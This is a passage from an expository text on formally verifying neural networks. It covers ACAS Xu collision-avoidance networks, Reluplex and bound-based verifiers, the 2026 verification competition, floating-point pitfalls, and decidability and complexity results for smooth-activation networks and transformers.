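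Rounding creates another gap, because the solver adds the trees' outputs exactly while the deployed program rounds after each addition. Kumar converted the thresholds and outputs to the program's 32-bit format and ran every counterexample on the real model, but a refutation gives no input to run. The proof of specification B still holds with rounding, because rounding can make two different totals equal but never reverses their order. A proof that a total never rises above zero is less certain to hold, since rounding could raise a total from just below zero to above it.

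## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks on real and floating-point numbers

A decision tree only compares its inputs with fixed thresholds. Most neural networks multiply and add their inputs, so a slight change in one input can change every number that follows. Binarized networks avoid this by passing only bits between neurons. A prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a standard test case for networks that compute with ordinary numbers.

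ACAS Xu advises an aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft is nearby. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks can replace the table and takes up less than three megabytes. The array has one network for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

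Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second.

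Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tried to prove ten properties of these networks. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is almost directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the aircraft, with both flying at 960 feet per second or more. The property applies to 42 of the networks, leaving out three that are used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and at least a minute remains before vertical separation is lost.

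At those speeds, two aircraft at the same altitude would meet in less than a second. The property therefore concerns only the advice, so proving it doesn't show that following the advice would prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an earlier analysis of an ACAS X controller, done to find regions where collisions can't occur.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

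Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers. Each neuron adds its weighted inputs and a bias, as in a binarized network, but then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit). This function leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Over the real numbers, such a network has no finite clausal form. But each neuron has only two modes, active if its total is at least zero and inactive if its total is at most zero. (At exactly zero, both modes give the same output.) Once we fix the mode of every neuron, the network becomes a linear function, and we can use linear programming to check whether that case contains a violation. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ cases.

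An SMT solver can use one Boolean variable per neuron to choose whether the neuron is active or inactive, and handle the rest with linear arithmetic. Katz and colleagues use an example with one input x and two neurons. The first outputs u = ReLU(x), the second outputs v = ReLU(−x), and the network outputs y = u + v. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The negated property is y > 1, with the same limits on x. Let p mean that the first neuron is active and q that the second is.

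| p | q | Output | Why y > 1 is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | y = x − x | y is 0 |
| true | false | y = x | x is at most 1 |
| false | true | y = −x | x is at least −1 |
| false | false | y = 0 | y is 0 |

After each contradiction, the arithmetic procedure returns a clause that rules out that combination of modes.

1. not-p or not-q
2. not-p or q
3. p or not-q
4. p or q

Resolving clauses 1 and 2 gives "not-p", resolving clauses 3 and 4 gives "p", and resolving these two results gives the empty clause. Resolution deals with the choice of modes, and arithmetic with the infinitely many inputs in each case.

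If each of 300 neurons can be active or inactive, they have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Many are impossible, but the general-purpose solvers of 2017 rarely ruled these out quickly enough. Katz and colleagues tested solvers on eight simple problems about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi solved three; it was quick when it could avoid splitting into cases, and otherwise ran out of time.

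### How Reluplex delayed the splits

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear arithmetic. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. If a value is outside its allowed range, the algorithm corrects it and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true. It stops when every value is in range or when it finds one it can't correct.

Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for the input to its ReLU and one for the output. It allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function and repairs them later. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, only after it has repaired the same neuron five times.

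Suppose we ask whether the small network can output a value between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0.

1. The output y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y = u + v, it raises u to 0.5 as well.
3. The first neuron now outputs 0.5 although its total is 0, so Reluplex raises the total to 0.5.
4. That total equals x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The second neuron's total becomes −0.5. Its output should then be 0, which it already is.

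All the conditions now hold, and Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting.

Reluplex also calculates limits on each neuron's total. If the total can't be negative, the neuron is always active and needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10 percent of the neurons often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. When a contradiction depends only on an early split, Reluplex undoes the later splits too, much as a clause-learning SAT solver jumps back over several decisions.

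Reluplex answered all eight of the simple questions, each in at most 93 seconds. It then proved the head-on property for all 42 networks in a total of just under eight hours. A property about slow intruders more than ten miles away was harder. Reluplex proved it for 41 of 45 networks, using about four and a half days and 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. Even for this property, the deepest chain of splits involved only 47 neurons on average.

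Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated a related property, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when a slow intruder is far away. These violations were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification.

Another counterexample exposed a real fault in one network. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should have either repeated that advice or advised "clear of conflict". For at least one input, it did neither, which contradicted the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the researchers expected retraining to fix it. Of the remaining properties, Reluplex proved five and ran out of time on one.

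Rounding errors could make these proofs wrong, because Reluplex calculated in floating-point arithmetic. Exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded a millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

### A reduction from SAT, and its repair

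Katz and colleagues also argued that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) agree with the conclusion but found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

The first half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which every clause has three literals. The proof turns a formula into a network. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, and not-c becomes 1 − c. The clause "a or b or not-c" then becomes

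1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

The value of a clause is 1 if at least one of its three literals is true and 0 if all three are false. The network adds these values, so a formula with m clauses is satisfiable exactly when some choice of zeros and ones makes the output m.

The inputs are real numbers, however, so the construction also has to exclude values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added neurons that compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and required the result to be at most ε. Every value of x from 0 to 1 passes this test, not only values close to 0 or 1 as they claimed. At x = ½, for instance, both terms are 0.

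With this flaw, the construction would classify every 3-SAT formula as satisfiable. If we set every variable to ½, the three literals of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause has the value 1. Sälzer and Lange instead require ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ to equal 0. The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x and ½, so the condition holds only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

The other half has to show that a violation always has a short proof. Katz and colleagues proposed using the violating input itself as the proof, but did not show that it can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use a list of the neurons' modes, which takes one bit per neuron. Linear programming can then check in polynomial time whether any input that produces those modes is a violation. Their argument also implies that if there is a violation, at least one violating input can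 be written with a manageable number of digits.

The problem therefore takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. However, Sälzer and Lange prove that it remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard if every weight and bias is zero, a fixed negative value or a fixed positive value.

### Bounds before branches

The leading tools now start by calculating bounds on the network's output and split into cases only if the bounds are too loose. The simplest method gives each neuron an interval. In the two-neuron network, if x is between −1 and 1, then u and v are each between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove that y is at most 1, because the separate intervals don't capture the fact that u and v can't both be large.

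Linear bounds keep some of that information. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from 0 at −1 to 1 at 1. This means that

u ≤ (x + 1)/2 and v ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without any splits.

In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up, so the final bound may be too loose. If so, the tool picks a neuron and treats its active and inactive modes as separate branches. That neuron is exactly linear in each branch, so the bounds become tighter. The tool continues until it has proved the property in every branch or found a counterexample. A complete proof is a tree of splits with an arithmetic contradiction at the end of each branch, so we can read it as a resolution proof, just as we can with a failed DPLL search.

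The tool α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, does these calculations on graphics processors, which can handle many branches at once. It adjusts the bounding lines by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound as much as possible, and takes each split into account when calculating the bounds. For smaller networks, it can also use whole-number optimisation. Another tool, NeuralSAT, combines similar bounds with the conflict-driven clause learning used in modern SAT solvers.

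### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared such tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN first, Vibecheck second and NeuralSAT fourth. The α,β-CROWN team had already won four years in a row by 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). Vibecheck's developers created it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

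The competition had 3,618 queries about 553 networks. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and biases, while the largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million. The 18 queries about VGGNet16 range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 colour values. A single-pixel change leaves most of the calculation fixed, so a tool that can answer a query about one can't necessarily prove other properties of a network that large.

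Time limits are another sign of progress. The 186 ACAS Xu queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, also ran the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on six image classifiers, with 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to decide 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or about 5 percent, and 14 percent of those for the hardest network. The six networks were specially trained to be provably robust, so the tool would probably do worse on ordinary ones.

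The best of the six at resisting changes of 8/255 was provably correct on 35.5 percent of CIFAR10 images. The best binarized network in Jia and Rinard's study reached 22.6 percent. Both figures are low for a component whose failure could hurt someone.

### Wrong answers in the competition

A correct answer earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150. The penalty is justified because, as Yang and colleagues note, tools in these competitions have repeatedly given wrong answers. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second must supply a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore earn 10 points if no other tool finds the violation.

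Two sets of queries address this problem. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from the usual search methods. SAT ReLU uses networks built from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, so the right answers are known. Its construction is similar to the one in the NP-completeness proof.

Some tools also report "proved" without having a proof. SobolBox, which came twelfth, samples many inputs and searches around the most promising ones. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, which its developer describes as unsound. Even if the organisers caught every error, this strategy would gain points on average as long as more than 15 in 16 of its claims were right, which would be a poor standard for aircraft. NNV, which came fifth, includes a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

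### Certificates with arithmetic

Competitors must supply an input for each violation they claim, but they don't have to supply a certificate when they claim a proof. Such a certificate can mix clause steps and arithmetic steps, like the ones Philipp's agents added to z3. For the two-neuron network, the certificate would list the four contradictions in the table and the three resolution steps.

A checker can confirm the arithmetic with exact fractions, so rounding errors in the solver can't lead to a false proof. But the certificate has to cover every branch, which could mean more than a million contradictions for a search like Reluplex's longest. As with SAT, some safe networks have no short certificate unless NP equals coNP.

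Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce certificates of this kind. It was not among the 13 tools ranked in 2026. In 2025, Yang and colleagues wrote that certification for neural network verifiers was still at an early stage, and reported that no fully verified checker existed for ordinary networks. That same year, researchers including Katz published a checker for Marabou's certificates, with a correctness proof in the theorem prover Imandra.

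### The network as a string of bits

All these proofs are about the network as a function on real numbers, but the aircraft's computer uses floating-point arithmetic, in which the network can be written as a finite set of clauses.

If the five inputs and five scores are 32-bit numbers, writing one clause for every possible input and every output bit would take about 2 × 10⁵⁰ clauses. Tseitin's encoding needs far fewer, but still more than 100 million for a network with 13,000 weights. Each weight requires multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers, which involves multiplying two 24-bit whole numbers. The schoolbook method does this with 576 "and" gates and nearly as many one-bit adders, or roughly 10,000 clauses. The total doesn't include the circuits that align, add and round the results. Since the weights are constants, a program could simplify many of these gates. But multiplication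 circuits are known to be hard for SAT solvers, so even the simplified formula might be too hard to solve.

The formula also has to fix the order of the additions, because two software libraries that add in different orders can compute different functions from the same weights. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. A neuron that adds 16,777,216, then 1, then −16,777,216 therefore gets a total of 0, but if it adds the two large numbers first, it gets 1, which is the correct answer over the reals.

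*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard file formats for neural networks don't record enough of these details. An engineer who wants to verify what the computer will do has to start from the program code.

### A larger input with a smaller output

Manino and colleagues give an example of a property that holds over the reals but fails in code. SoftSign, a function that some networks use instead of ReLU, divides x by 1 + |x|. Over the reals, its output always rises as x rises.

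For x = 15, a computer calculates SoftSign exactly, as 15/16 = 0.9375. The counterexample uses a slightly larger input, about 15.0000029. Adding 1 gives about 16.0000029, which lies exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the usual rounding rule gives the higher one, about 16.0000038. This makes the denominator slightly too large, so the final result rounds to 0.93749994, which is less than the result for 15. A proof that the mathematical SoftSign function never decreases therefore doesn't hold for the program.

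The error is tiny, but it could change a classifier's choice between two nearly equal scores. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which numerical differences were large enough to invalidate many proofs from neural network verifiers.

The competition faced the same difficulty because its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke a query's limits by a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property while another gave a counterexample, and both would be right under the rules. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that gave the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

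### Verifying the code directly

General software verifiers take a program and a property, and look for inputs that make the program violate the property. They can reason about floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. To test whether these verifiers can handle neural networks, Manino and colleagues wrote 912 short C programs, each with a property already known to hold (450 programs) or fail (462). The programs range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

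For functions of one 32-bit number, the researchers proved the right answer by trying all roughly four billion possible values. Such a complete test would be impossible for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs.

The researchers then ran eight leading verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for a 2024 software verification competition. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11 percent of the programs, the wrong answer for 3 percent, and no answer for the remaining 86 percent or so. Roughly a fifth of the answers they gave were therefore wrong, and a wrong answer is worse for a safety argument than no answer.

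The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, partly because they poorly supported standard mathematical functions such as the exponential, whose exact rounding varies between libraries. But giving them code for these functions made little difference.

Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the researchers released an earlier version of the benchmark. The new version has had a smaller effect so far. Results for older versions of ESBMC, one of the eight tools, show that its performance sometimes fell from one release to the next.

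### Proofs with a margin

Until software verifiers improve, an engineer can try to prove a stronger property over the real numbers and bound the rounding error separately. For the head-on encounter, suppose the score for some turn is always at least 0.01 lower than the score for "clear of conflict". If rounding changes each score by less than 0.005, the turn still has the lower score in the deployed program, so the network never advises "clear of conflict".

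The bound on rounding error has to cover the order of operations that the deployed program uses, so changing the library or processor may require a new calculation. If the stronger property fails, the program may still be safe with a smaller margin, so the engineer learns little from the failure.

The verifier's own rounding is a separate problem. A tool that calculates bounds can deal with it by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, though this makes the tool slower and less precise. PyRAT came third in the competition, and its developers say its results remain sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. They don't make the same claim for graphics processors, which PyRAT uses for larger networks.

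## Smooth activations and transformers

A complete search over a ReLU network must end because each neuron has only two linear modes. Many networks instead use smooth activation functions, whose graphs are curved. Two common ones are the sigmoid, with outputs between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), with outputs between −1 and 1.

sigmoid(x) = eˣ / (eˣ + 1)

tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

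Neither sigmoid nor tanh is linear on any interval, so no finite list of linear cases exactly describes a network that uses either function.

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, also use the exponential function. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer calculates a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying numbers from their two lists. The softmax function then turns each token's scores s₁, s₂ and so on into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The layer averages the tokens' lists with these weights, and a small ordinary network processes the result.

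### Tarski's exponential function problem

Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides the truth of any statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number". Tarski's exponential function problem is whether such a procedure exists when the statements may also contain eˣ. The problem has been open since the 1950s, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists it as open.

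Adding functions to a decidable theory can make it undecidable. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that no procedure can decide the statements once they may also contain the sine function and the constants π and log 2. The sine of πx is zero exactly when x is a whole number, so such statements can describe equations in whole numbers, which no program can decide in general. The exponential function doesn't repeat like this on the real numbers.

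One difficulty with eˣ is determining whether an expression built from exponentials is exactly zero. If it isn't, a program can show this by calculating enough digits. But if it is, every digit calculated will be 0, and those digits alone can't rule out a nonzero digit later.

Schanuel's conjecture would rule out unexpected equalities. Marker (2003) gives the exact statement in *re: question on decidability of exponentiation and bounded sine*. It concerns n complex numbers x₁, ..., xₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are. The conjecture is that at least n of the 2n numbers x₁, ..., xₙ, e^x₁, ..., e^xₙ are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. For 1 and iπ, it would imply that no such equation connects e and π,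 which nobody has proved.

Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that if Schanuel's conjecture is true, Tarski's problem has a positive answer. A version of the conjecture for real numbers is enough, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Model theory of the real exponential function*. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, reached the same conclusion in a new way, again assuming the conjecture. They gave a list of axioms from which every true statement of this kind follows, so a program could decide any such statement by searching through all proofs until it found one of the statement or its negation. But *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) still calls Schanuel's conjecture "widely open".

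### Networks that can multiply

Isac and colleagues proved a theorem about neural networks with rational weights that use four activation functions: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is the natural logarithm of ReLU(x) + 1. A program that decides every verification question about such networks exists if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer.

For one direction, we can replace "y = sigmoid(x)" with the equation (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ and translate the other functions similarly, so a procedure that decides statements with eˣ would settle every question about the network.

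The other direction has to show that questions about networks can express multiplication and exponentials, although a network only multiplies its variables by fixed weights. The first step is to build the logarithm. For any x between 0 and 1, let a be the number whose sigmoid is x, and b the number whose tanh is x. Then

a − 2b + NLReLU(x) = ln x

This holds because a is ln x − ln(1 − x), 2b is ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x), and NLReLU(x) is ln(1 + x). When x is 0.5, a is 0, −2b is −1.0986 and NLReLU(x) is 0.4055, which add up to −0.6931, or ln 0.5. The property can force a and b to have the right values by requiring two neurons to output x.

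Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, since ln(pq) = ln p + ln q for positive p and q. The question can therefore include the constraint that one variable is the product of two others. It can also include the function e^(1/(1+x²)), and Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that deciding statements with this function would settle Tarski's problem.

The proof needs NLReLU, which few networks use, and Isac and colleagues hope to remove this requirement. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, their theorem gives just the first direction. A procedure for Tarski's problem would decide questions about these networks, but the questions might be decidable even if Tarski's problem has a negative answer. Earlier work that they cite proves that such questions are decidable for sigmoid-type networks with a single hidden layer.

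*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) lists lower bounds that Wurm proved for other activation functions. If a network uses the exponential function, the bell curve e^(−x²) or the arctangent, exact verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Theorists expect this problem to be harder than SAT.

### A true bound that intervals can't prove

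Engineers can prove particular properties even though the decidability problem is open. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and outputs tanh(x), and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.77. Since tanh increases with x, its largest value here is tanh(1), which equals 1 − 2/(e² + 1). Given only that e² is between 7.38 and 7.40, a verifier can calculate that tanh(1) is between 0.761 and 0.762, which proves the property.

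The example can be extended with a second neuron that has weight 0 and bias 1, so it always outputs tanh(1). The new property is that the first neuron's output never exceeds the second's. This is also true, but the two outputs are equal when x is 1. The verifier computes an upper bound of 0.762 for the first output and a lower bound of 0.761 for the second, so it cannot rule out that the first exceeds the second by up to 0.001.

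More digits make this gap smaller but never close it, because tanh(1) is irrational and the verifier's lower and upper bounds for it always differ. Splitting the range of x doesn't close it either. The verifier can prove the property for x up to 0.9, then up to 0.99, but the piece that contains 1 always remains unproved. A person can prove the property in one line by using the fact that tanh is increasing.

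The interval method is sound but incomplete, meaning it can't prove every true statement. We could fix this example by adding a rule about increasing functions, but larger networks can produce equalities for less obvious reasons. In 2023, Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm that always stops with the right answer for networks with smooth activations.

### Decisions with a stated error

Another approach is to allow a small error of a stated size. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines a procedure that takes a formula and a positive number δ. It reports either that the formula is unsatisfiable or that a weakened formula, in which each comparison may be off by up to δ, is satisfiable. If both are true, either answer is correct.

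In the first example, the negated property is "tanh(x) > 0.77". With δ = 0.001, the weakened formula is "tanh(x) > 0.769", which no x between 0 and 1 satisfies. The procedure must therefore report "unsatisfiable", which proves the property. With δ = 0.01, the weakened formula is "tanh(x) > 0.76", which x = 1 satisfies, so the procedure may raise a false alarm. The margin is about 0.0084, and any smaller δ guarantees a proof.

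The second example has no margin. The weakened formula is satisfiable for every δ, so a solver that relies on intervals will report a possible violation every time. The engineer could instead ask for a proof that the first output never exceeds the second by more than 0.001. A small enough δ guarantees such a proof.

The error affects only the alarms. If the procedure reports "unsatisfiable", the original formula has no solution, so a safety proof is as strong as before. I therefore think δ-decisions suit safety work, where engineers need a margin for rounding errors anyway.

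Gao and colleagues proved that such procedures exist for many functions, including exponentials and sines, if every variable has a bounded range. A companion paper, *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), extends this to statements with "for every" and "there is", again over bounded ranges. Allowing a small error therefore makes some undecidable problems decidable. Their solver, dReal, also produces proofs of its answers that a theorem prover can check, according to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014).

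Verifying networks with smooth activations is comparable in difficulty to SAT. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that finding the range of a smooth network's output, up to a stated error, is NP-complete. They also show how adding neurons can reduce a more complicated property to a question about a single output. For example, if p and q are two outputs, then −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q) is at least zero exactly when p and q are both at least zero. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that a robust version of verification is NP-complete for the smooth activations tanh, sigmoid and GELU, the last of which is common in transformers.

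### Texts of unlimited length

Transformers are also hard to verify because their input can be a text of any length, a difficulty unrelated to the exponential function. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts at least one text. Many safety properties reduce to this question. For instance, to prove that a transformer accepts only texts in which every key is followed by a permitted value, we have to show that it accepts no text that breaks this rule.

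They proved that no program can answer this question for every transformer in a certain class. These transformers use hardmax instead of softmax. Hardmax divides all the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score. Each token's list includes its position i and the sum of the numbers from 0 to i, and a ReLU network may adjust the scores.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle that no program can solve in general. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles from a finite set can form a triangle, given rules about which tiles may be neighbours and a required first and last tile. A text can list such a triangle row by row, with one token per tile. If we number the rows from 0, the tile directly below a tile in row i comes i + 1 places later in the text.

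Two layers of the transformer compute each tile's row and column. A third finds the previous tile, the next tile and the tile below, and checks the rules. A fourth combines the results, and the transformer accepts the text only if every check succeeds. It therefore accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The theorem still holds if each of the transformer's numbers has only about as many bits as it takes to write the text's length.

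Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether a program can decide if a softmax transformer accepts at least one text. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that no program can, even for simpler transformers with two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens.

Their proof uses Yuri Matiyasevich's theorem that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A transformer can test a solution by counting letters. For example, the equation x² = 2y² + 1 has the solution x = 3 and y = 2, which we can write as the text "aaabb". If all attention scores are equal, softmax gives each of n tokens the weight 1/n, and the layer calculates each letter's share of the text. A second layer can multiply the share of a's by the share of b's by averaging a list that holds the share of b's at every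 "a" and zero elsewhere.

Equal scores make all the exponentials in the softmax formula equal, so they cancel. The undecidability comes entirely from the unlimited length of the text and the precision needed to count its letters, so it would remain even if somebody solved Tarski's problem.

If one of these counting transformers accepts a forbidden text, a program can find it by trying all texts in order of length. But every sound verifier must fail to prove some safe transformers safe. With first-order rules the reverse is true, because a search always finds a proof if there is one but may miss a counterexample. The limit on verifiers does not show that any particular transformer is impossible to verify. For example, a transformer whose last layer ignores its input and always rejects is easy to verify.

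### Decidable but very costly

Limiting the text's length or the precision of the numbers makes the question decidable. The table gives the difficulty of deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one text under each restriction. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that a solution may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with exponential memory.

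| Restriction | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At most n tokens, with cost measured against n | NP-complete | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| At most n tokens, with cost measured against the number of digits in n | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Fixed-width numbers, repeating position information | In NEXPTIME | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Fixed-width numbers, any position information | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
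| Fixed-width numbers, attention to one token at a time | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

The completeness results in the first two rows apply to classes that include the hardmax transformers from the tiling proof. The third row covers both softmax and hardmax. A transformer with fixed-width numbers can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a very long text must contain parts that we can cut without changing the transformer's answer. If the transformer accepts at least one text, it accepts one of at most exponential length, so a program needs to search only up to that length.

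The counting construction also fails with fixed-width numbers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that with a constant number of bits, a transformer can't spread its attention evenly over texts of growing length. In the usual 16-bit floating-point format, for example, each token's weight of 1/n rounds to zero once the number of tokens n exceeds about 34 million.

The last row comes from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025). In the paper's model, each token attends only to the token with the highest score, and a fixed rule breaks ties by picking the first or the last. When attention is limited to earlier tokens and ties go to the last one, the transformer can compare each token with the most recent earlier token of the same kind. It can therefore check that a text lists the binary numbers in order, from 0000 through 0001 and 0010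 up to 1111.

The researchers arranged such counters in rows to build fairly small transformers that accept only extremely long texts. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with a number n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ tokens. For n = 9, that is more than 10¹⁵⁴ tokens. If accepting a text is the forbidden behaviour, no test could reveal it. If the tie-breaking rule instead makes every token pick the first match among earlier tokens, the problem's complexity drops to at most NEXPTIME.

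### If every deployed model is finite

No computer will ever process a text of 10¹⁵⁴ tokens. Every deployed model has a maximum input length and uses fixed-width numbers, so it is a finite function, and a program could decide any property of its output by trying every input. Tarski's problem doesn't arise either, since the computer calculates a rounded approximation of eˣ.

This objection is correct, so the obstacle to verifying a deployed language model is size, not undecidability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. A SAT solver doesn't have to try them one by one, but it needs a formula that describes the model.

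Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up a terabyte at eight bits each. The weights are constants, so the solver doesn't have to search for them, but the formula has to describe the calculations that use them. The model uses about 32 billion weights for each token. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers by the schoolbook method takes roughly 1,000 clauses, so the multiplications for a single token would take about 32 trillion clauses. The largest formula that Narodytska and colleagues built for a binarized network had 12 million.

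Simplifying the multiplications by known constants would shrink this formula, perhaps considerably, but a text of 100 tokens would make it another 100 times larger. Finite precision can make verification harder in theory. Isac and colleagues cite a result that verifying networks with fixed-width numbers is PSPACE-hard when the properties concern strings of bits, whereas verifying ReLU networks over the real numbers is NP-complete.

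These figures are for the whole formula, but a particular property may have a much shorter proof. For example, an attention average can't exceed the largest number averaged, so if every number is at most 5, the result is at most 5, whatever the weights are. Practical verifiers for transformers build on simple bounds like this one.

### Bounds for attention

As with ReLU networks, most transformer verifiers calculate bounds layer by layer. Attention makes this harder because it multiplies variables together, which the layers of an ordinary network don't do. If x and y are between 0 and 1, their product is at least 0 and at least x + y − 1, and at most x and at most y. These bounds are linear, so a verifier can pass them on to the next layer, but they can be loose. When x and y are both ½, the bounds show only that the product is between 0 and ½, although it is ¼.

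*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) aims to tighten the bounds on these products. It also describes earlier work on transformers that use sparsemax instead of softmax. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the weights add up to 1. Because sparsemax contains no exponentials, a solver that handles quadratic constraints and integer variables can verify the transformer exactly, but this does not scale as well as computing bounds.

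*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) improved the bounds on softmax itself. Suppose an attention layer takes a weighted average of the values 3, 1 and 0, and all we know is that each value's score is between 0 and 1. If we bound each weight separately, we find that each is at most 0.576, so the average is at most 3 × 0.576 + 1 × 0.576, or about 2.30. This bound is too high because the three weights add up to 1, so the first two can't both be 0.576.

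Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved that the largest average occurs when every score is at either the top or bottom of its range. There are eight such combinations here, but only four need checking, because the high scores must go to the largest values. Giving a score of 1 to the value 3 and a score of 0 to the other two produces the maximum, about 1.94. With 100 tokens, 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations need checking.

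They also proved that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the ranges of the scores alone. The method is still incomplete, because the scores in a transformer all depend on the same input and may never reach the ends of their ranges together. It certified more cases than earlier methods on attention models for MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs, and it matched or beat slower methods that split the problem into smaller ones.

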